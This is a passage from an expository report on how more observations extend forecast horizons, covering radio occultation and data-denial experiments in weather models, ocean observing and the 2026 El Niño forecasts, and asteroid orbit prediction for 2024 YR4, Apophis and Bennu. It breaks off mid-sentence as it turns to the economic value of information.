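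*Impact of high-volume GNSS Radio Occultation data* (Christophersen, Ruston and Tyndall, 2026) describes the same problem in the US Navy's global model. Raising the number of profiles from about 6,000 to 28,000 a day amplified the model's existing errors in temperature and pressure height, and made height forecasts more than 3% worse across most regions. Humidity forecasts improved above the lowest kilometre or so. After a correction for the average mismatch between the profiles and the model, the same profiles improved height and temperature forecasts by more than 3% in many regions.

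These corrections have weaknesses. The Met Office reduced two physical constants in its bending calculation, by 0.05% and 3.5%, and Bowler and Lewis admit that neither change has a clear theoretical justification. The Navy's most successful method shifted the observations towards the model, which Christophersen and colleagues warn may hide and reinforce the model's biases. The method keeps the random part of the new information but gives up one of the main advantages of radio occultation, which is that its readings are accurate enough to expose such biases.

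Even after its corrections, the Met Office got its best results with 20,000 profiles a day rather than 35,000. The smaller set left out several groups of satellites. Bowler and Lewis also tried a different set of about 20,000 that included some of those satellites, and it produced worse forecasts than the original 20,000. The choice of profiles can therefore matter as much as the last doubling of their number.

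### What a doubling is worth in time

The Met Office tests covered wind, temperature and pressure height at many levels and lead times, so they give a better idea of the overall benefit than temperature at 200 hPa alone. The average error fell with the logarithm of the number of profiles, up to 20,000. In Bowler and Lewis's 2025 preprint, each doubling reduced the error by 0.71 percentage points when forecasts were compared with ECMWF's analyses, and by 0.40 when they were compared with direct observations. If errors double every 1.5 to 2.3 days, doubling the profiles from 20,000 to 40,000 would lengthen a forecast by roughly 15 to 35 minutes.

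For reductions this small, the time gained is almost proportional to the percentage, so each doubling adds about the same amount of time. The horizon formula combined with the square-root rule also gives a constant gain for each doubling of the number of readings, but that gain is half an error-doubling time, or 18 to 28 hours, which is some 50 to 80 times the measured gain. This doesn't contradict the formula, which assumes that the readings are the only source of information and that all errors in the starting state shrink together. Radio occultation supplied only 2–3% of the observations ECMWF used in 2013, and doubling it leaves the errors in low-level humidity or ocean winds nearly unchanged.

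No one has doubled every instrument at once, so the gain from enlarging the whole network hasn't been measured. The best indication comes from the simulation in which a tenfold cut in starting error extended forecasts by three to five days. But the simulation reduced the error directly, so it doesn't show how many instruments such a cut would take.

### Taking instruments away

Data-denial experiments withhold observations to measure how much they improve forecasts. Those on the global network usually withhold a whole class of instrument for months. Bormann, Lawrence and Farnan (2019), in *Global observing system experiments in the ECMWF assimilation system*, withheld five classes in turn over two seasons, eight months in all. The main forecast scores depended most on microwave satellite instruments and on conventional observations, which come from balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations.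 Infrared instruments added robustness.

Polar-orbiting satellites carry many of the microwave and infrared instruments. In tests with ECMWF's system, losing both the European and the American polar satellites reduced forecast skill by about 12 hours over Europe and North America, and by 24 hours in the southern hemisphere. At the historical rate of improvement, those losses equal five years of progress in the north and ten in the south. Losing one of two polar satellites made only a marginal difference, because the other largely compensated.

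Overlap of this kind makes each instrument look dispensable. Suppose ten instruments measure the same quantity, each with an independent error as large as the forecast's. Precisions (the inverses of error variances) add, so the error variance is 1/11 of the forecast's with all ten instruments and 1/10 with nine. Losing one instrument raises the typical error by 5%, which shortens the useful forecast by 1.7 hours if errors double daily. Losing all ten shortens it by 42 hours, more than twice the 17 hours found by adding up ten single losses. A government that judged each instrument by its own data-denial experiment could cut them one after another, and each cut would shorten the forecast more than the previous one.

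Instruments can also depend on one another, so losing one can do more damage than the loss of its readings alone. Weather centres use radio occultation as a fixed reference to correct drifting biases in satellite radiation measurements. In the American ROMEX test, removing all the occultation profiles also made the system reject slightly more balloon readings, because its short forecasts agreed with them less well.

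### Two losses nobody planned

Airliners measure wind and temperature as they fly and send the readings to weather services. When the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, these reports fell by about 75% by late April 2020. James, Benjamin and Jamison estimated that year how losing aircraft reports affects forecasts from NOAA's short-range model for North America. Withholding about 80% of the reports degraded the forecasts 30–60% as much as withholding all of them. The remaining fifth therefore provided 40–70% of the benefit, which corresponds to the benefit growing as the number of reports raised to a power between about 0.2 and 0.6. This exponent was 0.51 for the ROMEX temperatures and at most a third in the simulations of Harnisch and colleagues, so quite different instruments show similar diminishing returns.

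The loss was much harder to find in actual global forecasts. An early analysis by Ying Chen reported that temperature forecasts had become noticeably worse where air traffic had been heavy. Ingleby and colleagues replied in 2021 that its method was too simple, and that global forecasts showed no clear decline. Forecast skill varies so much between days and between seasons that comparing years can easily hide a small loss or show a false one. ECMWF had a better estimate from a 2019 experiment, in which removing all aircraft data made short-range wind and temperature forecasts at cruising height up to 15% worse. The network was also gaining other data in 2020, including the 9,000 daily occultation profiles that Lonitz and Healy studied, and these additions probably hid part of the loss.

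The second loss was smaller. In February and March 2025 the US National Weather Service, short of staff, suspended balloon launches at Kotzebue in Alaska, Omaha in Nebraska and Rapid City in South Dakota, and halved them at six other stations. That removed about 12 of roughly 180 launches a day. If the benefit of balloons grows as the square root of their number, the cut reduced the American balloon network's contribution to forecasts by about 3%, far too little to show up in global scores. This average can hide larger regional losses, because most of the affected stations were in or near the northern Great Plains, and Kotzebue has few neighbouring stations to fill the gap. A fair test would rerun an earlier year's forecasts without the same launches and score them for the regions downwind. Natural variation would obscure the effect in a comparison of 2025 with 2024, as it did for the loss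 of aircraft data.

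## Ocean observing and seasonal forecasts

No weather network seems likely to push daily forecasts far past two weeks. Yet forecasters can often predict El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that disturbs weather in much of the world, about six months ahead, because errors in the estimated state of the ocean grow slowly. If these errors doubled every two months and errors in the atmosphere doubled every day, then by the horizon formula, measurements ten times more accurate would extend the ocean forecast by 6.6 months and the weather forecast by 3.3 days.

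A seasonal forecast is also easier because it gives the odds that a whole season will be warmer or wetter than usual, not the weather on a particular day. If spells of weather last five days and are independent, a 90-day season contains 18 of them, and averaging over the season makes their random part about four times smaller (√18). A warm ocean shifts the odds all season, so averaging does not shrink its effect.

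### The heat below the surface

The trade winds normally push warm surface water west towards Indonesia, while cold water rises off South America. During El Niño the winds weaken and warm water spreads east, which weakens the winds further. La Niña is the opposite, cold phase, and scientists call the whole cycle the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, or ENSO. They measure it by the surface temperature in a stretch of the central Pacific called Niño 3.4. By the traditional definition, El Niño requires a three-month average at least 0.5 °C above normal there for at least five months in a row (Ludescher, Meng and colleagues, 2026, *Climate network and complexity based ENSO forecast for 2026*).

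Most of the advance warning of an El Niño comes from below the surface. The Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026), a briefing from the NOAA office that issues the American outlooks, shows that the heat in the top 300 m along the equator peaks before an El Niño and in its early stages. When the easterly winds weaken, they usually start a Kelvin wave, which crosses the Pacific from west to east in about two months and pushes down the thermocline, the boundary between warm upper water and cold deep water. Before the El Niño of 2026, extra heat began to build up below the surface in mid-December 2025, but the surface of the east-central Pacific did not start warming steadily until mid-April.

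El Niño forecasts that span the northern spring are less reliable, a problem called the spring predictability barrier. Stockdale (2026) explains in *How confident should we be in a prediction of El Niño?* that changes in the tropical Pacific from March to May are naturally harder to predict. The outlook usually becomes clearer in late May and June, once the winds and the ocean start to reinforce each other. Ludescher and colleagues put the reliable warning time of operational forecasts at around six months. They add that in spring, even forecasts on which more than three quarters of the ensemble agree are often false alarms.

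### Moorings and floats

Nobody predicted the 1982–83 El Niño. According to *White Paper #3*, a review of ENSO research, that failure prompted the United States and its partners to build the Tropical Atmosphere Ocean (TAO) array. US CLIVAR's *Variations* (2015) dates the array's completion to about 1994, when nearly 70 moored buoys were reporting in real time. In 2000, Japanese TRITON buoys replaced those in the western part of the array.

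According to *Evaluation of the Tropical Pacific Observing System* (Fujii, Cummings and colleagues, 2015), sensors on each mooring line in the tropical Pacific array record the temperature every hour, at depths 20 to 50 m apart around the thermocline. Kelvin waves are so long that moorings can follow them from 500 to 1,000 km apart along the equator and about 200 km apart from north to south. Forecasting systems don't need hourly readings of such slow waves, so they often average the readings before using them. They would benefit more from sensors spaced about 10 m apart vertically.

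Argo floats, which multiplied after 2000, drift freely about 300 km apart. Every ten days, each float measures temperature and salinity at every metre from the depths to the surface. Currents near the equator carried early floats away while they transmitted data at the surface. Since 2014, newer floats with a faster satellite link have spent less time at the surface. Satellites also detect warm water, because it expands and raises the sea surface. However, their height readings usually change seasonal forecasts little when moorings and floats already supply much of the same information.

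### Forecasts without the ocean data

Fujii and colleagues report a data-denial experiment with two American forecasting systems, which made forecasts up to a year ahead from four dates a year between 2004 and 2011. The mooring data reduced errors in the surface temperature of the equatorial Pacific by 5–15% in both systems. Argo data generally helped less, although they corrected the sea level in the starting state more than the mooring data did. The moorings stand where errors in El Niño forecasts grow, which probably explains the difference.

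Some of the other effects were negative. Both models drifted towards their own climate during the forecast, and Fujii and colleagues call this drift a big obstacle to using the ocean data fully. Eight years also contain few El Niños, so the percentages are rough.

ECMWF ran a longer test, described in *Impact of the ocean in-situ observations on the ECMWF seasonal forecasting system* (2024). It repeated forecasts from every May and November between 1993 and 2015 without any readings taken in the water, but kept the surface temperatures. Losing the information about heat below the surface hardly changed forecasts of Pacific surface temperatures in the first month, but had a larger effect by the second season. In weather forecasts, by contrast, the benefit of radio occultation shrank with lead time. El Niño forecasts got worse without the in-water data, but removing only the Argo floats had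 no obvious effect on them.

In the same experiment, observations increased one error. Forecasts started in May with all the data showed Niño 3.4 warming by 0.5 °C per decade, while the real ocean had no significant trend. Without the in-water data, the false trend fell to 0.2 °C per decade. A growing observing network can produce such a trend because it corrects a model's bias more strongly over time, so later starting states differ from earlier ones for reasons unrelated to the climate.

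At ECMWF, ocean observations and their assimilation together extend El Niño forecasts by about two months. Without them, the forecasts would lose about 15 years of progress.

### The failing buoys of 2012 to 2014

The failure of many moorings then provided an unplanned test. According to Route Fifty's *Forecast warms for El Niño monitoring system* (2014), nearly half of them failed within two years because of age, neglect and vandalism, and the array was working at about 40% effectiveness.

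Fujii and colleagues compared five analyses of the equatorial Pacific, four of them from operational forecasting centres. All five were similar for the summer of 2010, but for the summer of 2013 they disagreed about how far east the warm subsurface water extended, which forecasters watch closely for signs of El Niño. Fujii and colleagues wanted further comparisons to show whether this one pair of seasons was typical.

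By March 2014 several centres were predicting an El Niño to rival those of 1982–83 and 1997–98. By mid-year it was clear that no such event would happen, according to *Progress in Observing and Predicting ENSO*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The missing buoys may have contributed to the error, but nobody can tell from the failed forecasts alone, because models have made large errors for other reasons too.

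*Impact of the TAO/TRITON Array on Reanalyses and Predictions* gives better evidence by comparing nine-month forecasts of the 2015 El Niño, rerun with and without the mooring data. Forecasts that began in January, July and October 2015 came closer to the observed event when they included the data. Eos, a magazine for Earth scientists, reports that the data helped most in the eastern Pacific, off South America. The array's decay also led to an international redesign of the observing system, TPOS 2020 (2016).

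### How far ahead El Niño can be forecast

Most of the recent claims of longer forecasts come from new methods rather than new instruments. In 2019 Yoo-Geun Ham and colleagues trained a neural network mainly on climate-model simulations, because the observed record contains too few El Niños. Its forecasts had a correlation above 0.5 with the observed El Niño index up to 17 months ahead. In 2024 Sen Zhao and colleagues reached 16 to 18 months with a compact set of equations that links the build-up of heat in the Pacific to temperature patterns in other oceans. *Diffusion Models Bridge Deep Learning and Physics in ENSO Forecasting* (2025) reports 26 months with the kind of AI model used to generate images.

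Beron-Vera (2026), in *Predictability of El Niño from Delayed Observations*, used even less data, predicting Niño 3.4 from its own past monthly values, much as delay embedding reconstructs a system from one variable. Which past values the model used, and how it represented them, mattered more than its complexity.

These horizons overstate how far ahead the forecasts are reliable. A forecast with a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the index. The tests are also mostly retrospective, and only 12 El Niños occurred between 1981 and 2025, so a method can fit them partly by luck. According to *Explore the Ideology of Deep Learning in ENSO Forecasts* (2026), deep learning has only partly overcome the spring barrier.

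The diffusion model's skill also declined after 2000, as the Argo floats were being deployed, but the floats can hardly have caused the decline. El Niño is probably easier to predict in some decades than in others, so comparing forecasts from before and after 2000 cannot show what the floats added.

Ludescher and colleagues use a statistical method based on a different warning sign. In the year before an El Niño, air temperatures in the central and eastern equatorial Pacific usually become more closely correlated with those in the rest of the tropical Pacific. From 2012 to 2025 the method correctly predicted the onset or absence of El Niño in 13 of 14 years. It has little or no skill on data from climate models, so those models may lack a process that carries information through the spring. If so, part of the barrier is model error that better models could remove.

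### The forecasts for 2026

The statistical method failed in 2026, giving a 91.4% chance that no El Niño would begin. A second method, which measures disorder in the temperatures of the Niño 3.4 region, gave a 71.4% chance of a weak El Niño, peaking at about 0.84 °C. Ludescher and colleagues combined the two forecasts and got a 37.5% chance of El Niño. In January the Climate Prediction Center had put the chance of El Niño in late summer and early autumn at 61%.

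The first method's forecast depended on which reanalysis supplied the temperatures. The official forecast used an old American reanalysis. With ERA5, the correlations just crossed the lowest of the possible alarm thresholds, which, interpreted generously, meant an 81% chance of El Niño. The method has now made 13 correct forecasts out of 15.

Physics-based models did better, though not from the start of the year. At the beginning of March, WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (February 2026)* still forecast neutral conditions until July, with El Niño a possibility. Less than three weeks later, its *Global Seasonal Climate Update for April-May-June 2026* reported that nearly all models predicted El Niño by May. Their predictions of its strength varied much more. Stockdale notes that the April forecasts from eight centres ranged from 0.2 to 3.3 °C above normal by the end of the summer. That spring,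 the Red Cross and Red Crescent's Climate Centre quoted NOAA's forecasters as giving only a one-in-three chance of a strong event.

Hausfather (2026), in *The Strongest El Niño Ever*, collected the July runs of 14 models and found a median peak of 3.6 °C, far above the record of 2.75 °C. Nearly every model had predicted more warming with each monthly run since March, because the ocean kept warming faster than forecast. One American model had predicted about 4 °C in March, which seemed absurd at the time.

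At the start of December, WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* described this El Niño as the strongest since modern records began in 1950 and forecast a peak in December or January. The Climate Prediction Center is more cautious, probably because its index subtracts the average warming of the whole tropics. That index averaged 2.0 °C from August to October. The centre's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) for October gave an 83% chance of a record for October to December, but the November edition cut this to about 60%. The spring models therefore correctly predicted El Niño, but their peak values cannot be fully checked for another month or two.

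The year 2026 may also have been easier to forecast than most because it opened with a weak La Niña. EconoTimes' *Study Finds La Niña Starts Improve One-Year ENSO Forecast Skill* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 7,500 past forecasts, in which those that began during La Niña did better a year ahead than those that began in neutral conditions.

### Winds that ocean sensors cannot foresee

A westerly wind burst is a spell of west wind over the tropical Pacific that lasts days or weeks and can start a Kelvin wave. One developed at the end of February 2026 and continued through March. These bursts are weather, so nobody can forecast their timing months ahead. Moorings can detect the wave only after the wind has blown. GFDL's *May 2026 El Niño Predictions* (2026), from a NOAA laboratory, attributes the wide spread in its forecasts of the El Niño's strength to such chaotic weather.

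Winds add error to an ocean forecast much as a faulty model adds error to a weather forecast. Suppose again that ocean errors double every two months, and that unpredictable winds add 2.5% of the tolerable error each month. A forecast whose starting error is 10% of the tolerable error then lasts 5.3 months. Perfect knowledge of the ocean's starting state would extend it to 7.8 months, the most that better ocean sensing could achieve.

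More data might not have prevented the failure of the 2017 forecasts. In March and April, models favoured El Niño. The Pacific warmed until midsummer, then cooled into a La Niña outside the range of all three forecasting systems. Stockdale calls it the worst March forecast in 33 years of ECMWF's seasonal system, and rerunning the forecast with today's systems does not improve it. He suggests that the heat below the surface was stronger and more coherent in 2026 than in 2017, and so harder for the winds to disrupt. But scientists still don't fully understand what went wrong in 2017, so chance winds may not be the whole explanation.

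Once a wind burst has begun, newer data can still help forecasts. Some centres start part of their ensemble from conditions several days or weeks old, and those members may miss the burst. Starting every member from the latest winds would fix this without adding buoys.

### Two weeks to two months

Meteorologists call the range between weather forecasts and seasonal forecasts the "predictability desert". At this range, the starting state of the atmosphere has lost most of its influence, but the ocean and the soil do not yet dominate. Useful signals come from a few slow patterns, such as the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical rain that moves east around the globe over one to two months.

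*S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) introduces an AI model that forecasts only such slow components. Most AI weather models learn to predict the value at every grid point, including details that nobody can predict weeks ahead. This one compresses a week of global conditions into an abstract summary and learns to predict the next week's summary, so its training does not reward keeping details that do not help with that prediction. Separate networks then translate the summaries into temperature, pressure and rain. The table shows how well its forecasts and the average of ECMWF's 101-member ensemble correlate with observed departures from normal, for 102 starting dates between December 2023 and November 2025.

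| Weekly average | Model | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature over land | ECMWF | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| | S2S-JEPA | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Sea-level pressure | ECMWF | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| | S2S-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Rain over land | ECMWF | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| | S2S-JEPA | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

ECMWF was clearly better in week 3, when details of the starting state still mattered. By weeks 5 and 6, the AI model was significantly better for temperature and about equal for pressure and rain. The remaining skill is small, since a correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation.

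A lack of past data limits such models more than a lack of current readings does. Forty years of reanalysis contain thousands of separate examples of how weather changes in a day, but few of how it changes over a season. Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Range Distillation*, used simulations to supply more examples. They ran an AI model of the atmosphere and ocean from 200 starting dates for 90 years each, which took four hours on 96 graphics processors. Discarding the runs that became unstable left about 15,000 simulated years. They used these to train a second model that predicts the target week in one step, then adjusted it with real data.

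Its forecasts were about as good as ECMWF's, and better than those of the same kind of model trained on reanalysis alone. All of this improvement came from better use of existing observations. But even fairly large errors grow more slowly in the simulated atmosphere than in the real one. Martin and colleagues expect this to matter less for forecasts weeks ahead than for the first few days.

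## Asteroid orbits, where more observation keeps paying

Astronomers routinely forecast the paths of asteroids a century ahead. An asteroid can go years or decades between close encounters with planets, and during those gaps an error in its predicted position grows roughly in proportion to time instead of exponentially. The forecast horizon is then the tolerable error divided by the error added each year. Making that yearly error ten times smaller turns a 10-year forecast into a 100-year one, whereas in a chaotic system ten times the precision extends the forecast only by the time an error takes to double 3.3 times.

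### Fitting an orbit

Giuseppe Piazzi discovered Ceres, the first known asteroid, in 1801, but it soon moved too close to the Sun in the sky to observe. Carl Friedrich Gauss computed its orbit from Piazzi's few observations and correctly predicted where it would reappear. According to Farnocchia, Chesley and colleagues (2015), in *Orbits, Long-Term Predictions, and Impact Monitoring*, this was the first remarkable application of least squares, a method astronomers still use.

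A telescope measures only an asteroid's direction, as two angles on the sky. Six numbers define the orbit, for example three for position and three for velocity at one moment. A computer starts with a rough orbit, calculates where the asteroid should have appeared at each observation, and adjusts the six numbers to minimise

S = Σ (observed − computed)² / σ²

where σ is the typical error of each measurement. Many slightly different orbits fit almost as well as the best one, and together they make up the confidence region. *Global Asteroid Risk Analysis* (2014) describes it as long and thin, because astronomers usually know the path well but are less sure how far along it the asteroid is.

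Kepler's third law explains why the position error grows steadily. The time an asteroid takes to circle the Sun is proportional to a^(3/2), where a is half the length of its elliptical orbit. If the estimate of a is wrong by a small amount δa, each orbit adds the same timing error to the prediction. For a nearly circular orbit, this increases the position error by 3π δa per orbit. A 1 km error in a therefore produces a position error of 9.4 km after one orbit and 94 km after ten.

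### What a longer arc buys

An asteroid's arc is the time between its first and last observations. Suppose an asteroid moves in a straight line at constant speed, and astronomers measure its position twice, over an arc A, with an error of σ each time. The calculated speed is then wrong by about √2 σ/A, and the position predicted for a much later time T is wrong by about √2 σT/A.

If σ is 100 km and the forecast is for eight years ahead, a one-month arc gives an error of 13,600 km, slightly more than the Earth's diameter. A 16-month arc reduces it to 850 km. Matching that with a one-month arc would take 256 times as many observations, because averaging reduces error only by the square root of the number of observations. A longer arc can help even more with real orbits, because telescopes don't measure distance. Astronomers must infer it partly from how the asteroid's path bends, and the error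 in the measured bending is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the arc's length.

An old position therefore becomes more useful as the span of observations lengthens, unlike an old thermometer reading in a chaotic system, which soon becomes useless. In late 2004, astronomers estimated an almost 3% chance that Apophis, an asteroid about 375 m across, would hit the Earth in 2029. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) recall in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* that the alert ended within days, after astronomers found images of Apophis taken three months before its discovery.

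### 2024 YR4, observation by observation

The next comparable alert came twenty years later. ATLAS, an asteroid survey, discovered 2024 YR4 from Chile on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed the Earth at about twice the Moon's distance. It was about 60 m across, large enough to devastate a city. The table shows how the estimated chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 changed, using figures from a NASA review (2025) and, where marked, from the European Space Agency's log (ESA, 2025).

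| Date | New observations | Chance of Earth impact |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | Discovery, follow-up and images from the day before | about 0.05% |
| 21 January 2025 | Several weeks of follow-up by many telescopes | 0.55% |
| 27 January | Precise positions from the Very Large Telescope in Chile | just over 1% |
| 6 February | Further follow-up | 1.9% |
| 18 February | One position from each of two telescopes, after a gap around full moon | 3.1% |
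| 19 February | Very Large Telescope | 1.4% (ESA) |
| 21 February | More positions from large telescopes | 0.16% (ESA) |
| 24 February | More positions from large telescopes | 0.004% |

On 8 March, orbit specialists formally ruled out an impact with Earth, according to *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025). By then the asteroid was almost too faint for any telescope on the ground. The James Webb Space Telescope followed it until 11 May, which brought the total to 504 observations from 63 stations. Its chance of hitting the Moon rose from 3.8% to 4.3%.

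Webb found asteroid 2024 YR4 again on 18 and 26 February 2026, when it was about 400,000 times fainter than at discovery. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) report in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* that eight new position measurements cut the main uncertainty in its 2032 position from 23,000 km to 720 km. The asteroid will miss the Moon's centre by about 22,900 km, and it has no chance of hitting the Earth in the next 100 years.

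The gain came from waiting longer to observe again. Webb's positions from March 2025 were accurate to between 0.01 and 0.04 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), slightly better than the 0.05 arcseconds of 2026. But the 2025 observations extended the observed arc only a little beyond the last ground-based ones, and reduced the uncertainty by just 20%. By February 2026, the old orbit predicted the asteroid's place in the sky only to within 0.7 arcseconds. Averaging eight independent positions, each accurate to 0.05 arcseconds, reduces the error to 0.018 arcseconds. That is about 40 times smaller than the 0.7 arcseconds from the old orbit, which is close to the 32-fold improvement in the forecast.

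An older image could have settled the matter sooner. Micheli and colleagues searched archives back to 1998 and found no convincing trace of the asteroid, although *2024 YR4* (2026) has since identified several possible images from 2016. The orbit known at the end of the 2025 observations gave the asteroid's position in August 2016 only to within two arcminutes, so an image accurate to one arcsecond would have been 120 times more precise.

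### Why the probability rose first

The impact probability is roughly the share of the confidence region that the target covers. As the region shrinks, a target still inside it covers a larger share, so the probability rises. If the region shrinks enough to exclude the target, the probability drops to near zero.

The numbers for the Moon show this well. Before the 2026 observations, the best estimate put the asteroid 269,000 km from the Earth, measured along the direction of greatest uncertainty, and an impact required a value between 257,870 and 260,500 km. If the best estimate had stayed there while the error shrank, a bell curve would have given these probabilities:

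| Error in the forecast | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|
| 100,000 km | 1.0% |
| 23,000 km (the actual error) | 4.2% |
| 10,000 km | 6.5% |
| 5,000 km | 3.2% |
| 2,000 km | 0.001% |

The probability peaks when the error is about as large as the distance between the best estimate and the target. The new data also moved the best estimate, to 280,610 km. This was an ordinary shift of half the old error, but it left the estimate 28 times the new error away from the nearest path that hits the Moon.

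A rising probability is therefore weak evidence of a coming impact. If the calculations are right, about 99 of every 100 asteroids with a 1% chance of impact eventually drop to zero, and one climbs to 100%. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025) describes simulations from 4 February of how the risk might evolve. They showed that the probability would most likely fall below 0.1% but could pass 20% in the worst case.

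### Radar, sunlight and a spacecraft

Unlike a telescope, radar can measure an asteroid's distance, from the delay of the echo, and its speed towards or away from the Earth, from the change in the echo's frequency. The Goldstone radar in California could have reached 2024 YR4 only until about 29 December, before anyone knew that the asteroid might hit the Earth. NASA's review quotes the radar specialist Lance Benner, who thinks the Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, would probably have ended the alert early.

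In March 2021, astronomers used the Goldstone radar to measure the distance to the asteroid Apophis to within about 150 m, from 17 million km away. Together with telescope data, this reduced the position error for its 2029 flyby from hundreds of kilometres to a few, and ruled out an impact for at least 100 years.

At this precision, sunlight matters. An asteroid's surface absorbs sunlight and gives it off later as heat. Because the asteroid rotates, more of the heat leaves from the warm afternoon side, which gives a tiny push called the Yarkovsky effect. The push slowly changes the size of the orbit, and so the time each orbit takes. If a changes at a steady rate ȧ, the asteroid's displacement along a nearly circular orbit after time t is

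¾ n ȧ t²

where n is 2π divided by the orbital period. The asteroid Bennu, about 500 m across, circles the Sun in 1.2 years, and its orbit shrinks by about 285 m a year. That displaces it by 110 km in ten years and 11,000 km in a hundred. An unknown Yarkovsky push therefore makes the forecast error grow with the square of time, as *Non-gravitational Perturbations and Virtual Impactors* (2014) found for the asteroid 2009 FD.

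NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft stayed near Bennu from late 2018 to 2021, and radio signals to and from it gave Bennu's distance to within metres. Farnocchia, Chesley and colleagues (2021) used these data in *Ephemeris and hazard assessment for near-Earth asteroid (101955) Bennu* to measure how fast the orbit is shrinking, to within 0.2 m a year. On its own, that uncertainty adds only about 8 km to the error in Bennu's predicted position after a century.

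For 2024 YR4, the possible push adds 5% to the uncertainty in 2032. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, expects the push might become measurable at later encounters.

### Where chaos returns

Errors in an asteroid's predicted position grow slowly until it passes close to the Earth, and much faster afterwards. The Earth's gravity bends the asteroid's path by an amount that depends on how near it passes, so two possible paths a few kilometres apart before the encounter lead to slightly different orbital periods after it. Tommei and Valsecchi (2024), in *On the predictability horizon in Impact Monitoring of Near Earth Objects*, list Bennu's encounters as calculated before the OSIRIS-REx data were available. The table converts their figures to kilometres.

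| Encounter | Distance from Earth | Position error | Growth since the previous encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.0 million km | 1.3 km | – |
| 2054 | 5.9 million km | 11 km | 0.2 km a year |
| 2060 | 750,000 km | 15 km | 0.7 km a year |
| 2080 | 2.3 million km | 7,300 km | 360 km a year |
| 2135 | 300,000 km | 80,000 km | 1,300 km a year |

The 2060 encounter makes the error grow about 500 times faster. Over the whole 130 years, the error grows about 60,000-fold, an average of one doubling every eight years. At that rate, ten times the precision would extend the forecast by 27 years, much as in ordinary chaos.

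This magnification also creates keyholes, small regions near the Earth. An asteroid that passes through one will hit the Earth on a later orbit. Bennu's position error grows about 480-fold between 2060 and 2080, so a target as wide as the Earth in 2080 would correspond to a strip 27 km wide in 2060. Apophis, which will pass some 32,000 km above the Earth's surface on 13 April 2029, once had at least three possible routes to an impact exactly seven years later, circling the Sun six, five or four times in between. The keyhole for the six-orbit route was about 600 m wide, and better measurements showed that Apophis will miss it.

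Eventually an encounter stretches the confidence region all the way around the Sun. Tommei and Valsecchi call this a scattering encounter, and after it astronomers can only give probabilities. Bennu will have one in 2135, and this limit remains even with the OSIRIS-REx data. Farnocchia and colleagues put the total chance of an impact up to 2300 at 1 in 1,750. *The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years* (2023) describes a larger asteroid, 2003 QO104, whose simulated paths diverge after a slow encounter in 2220, despite decades of telescope observations and radar data.

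The planets' orbits are also chaotic, but errors in predicting them grow much more slowly. Jacques Laskar found in 1989 that in the inner Solar System a small error grows by a factor of e in about 5 million years. At that rate, an error of one metre in the Earth's position would grow to the distance between the Earth and the Sun in about 130 million years. Measuring the position to the millimetre would extend that time by only 35 million years. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated the next five billion years 2,501 times, with starting values for the size of Mercury's orbit spaced 0.38 mm apart. In about 1% of the runs, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that a collision with Venus or the Sun was possible.

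Even these horizons may be too long. In 2011, Laskar and colleagues found that the large asteroids Ceres and Vesta disturb each other so much that their positions become unpredictable after about 400,000 years. Their weak pull passes this uncertainty on to the planets, much as small eddies limit forecasts of large weather systems. The researchers concluded that nobody will ever precisely calculate the shape of the Earth's orbit more than 60 million years from the present.

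### Why observation pays here

Over a century or so, nothing comparable to those eddies disturbs most asteroids. Six numbers, or seven with the Yarkovsky effect, describe almost everything that matters about an asteroid's path, while a weather model has hundreds of millions of variables. The model of an asteroid's motion is also extremely accurate. Farnocchia, Chesley and colleagues reported in 2015 that the data for some asteroids are precise enough to measure accelerations to within a few millionths of a billionth of a metre per second squared. New observations therefore mostly correct the estimate of the starting state rather than compensate for errors in the model.

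Errors shared across observations still matter. Analysts gave less weight to some observations of 2024 YR4 that came without error estimates, and discarded others that relied on outdated star catalogues. NASA's review recommends two or three observatories per observing period, because one could introduce a bias and more than three could waste telescope time. The last eight positions from Webb, which came after more than 500 others, show that the timing of an observation can matter much more than the total number.

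### What the new surveys add

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile photographs the southern sky every few nights with an 8.4 m telescope. About ten hours of early images, released in June 2025, revealed 2,104 new asteroids, including seven near-Earth objects. NEO Surveyor, a NASA space telescope that has yet to launch, will detect asteroids by their heat, which makes dark ones easier to find. According to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026), such surveys should find hundreds of thousands of new near-Earth objects.

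Repeated surveys also lengthen observation arcs without anyone planning it. 2024 YR4 was bright enough in 2016, and probably in 2020, for a telescope like Rubin to record it if it was in the right part of the sky. With archives of such images, astronomers could trace a newly discovered asteroid back several years and rule out an impact within days, as they did with Apophis.

But discovering more small asteroids will also produce more alerts, and many of these objects fade before astronomers can determine their orbits. De Wit and colleagues considered a 10 m asteroid on the same orbit as 2024 YR4. Ground-based telescopes would have lost it in early February 2025, while its chance of hitting the Earth was still above 1%. Webb could have followed it well into March and ruled out an impact, but no other telescope can see objects that faint.

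## What a better forecast is worth

The Webb telescope cut the error in asteroid 2024 YR4's predicted position 32-fold. In economic terms, this was worth something only if someone would otherwise have acted differently, for example by preparing a mission to deflect it. Economists define the value of information as the expected gain from making a decision after seeing a signal, such as a forecast, instead of before. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) writes it as

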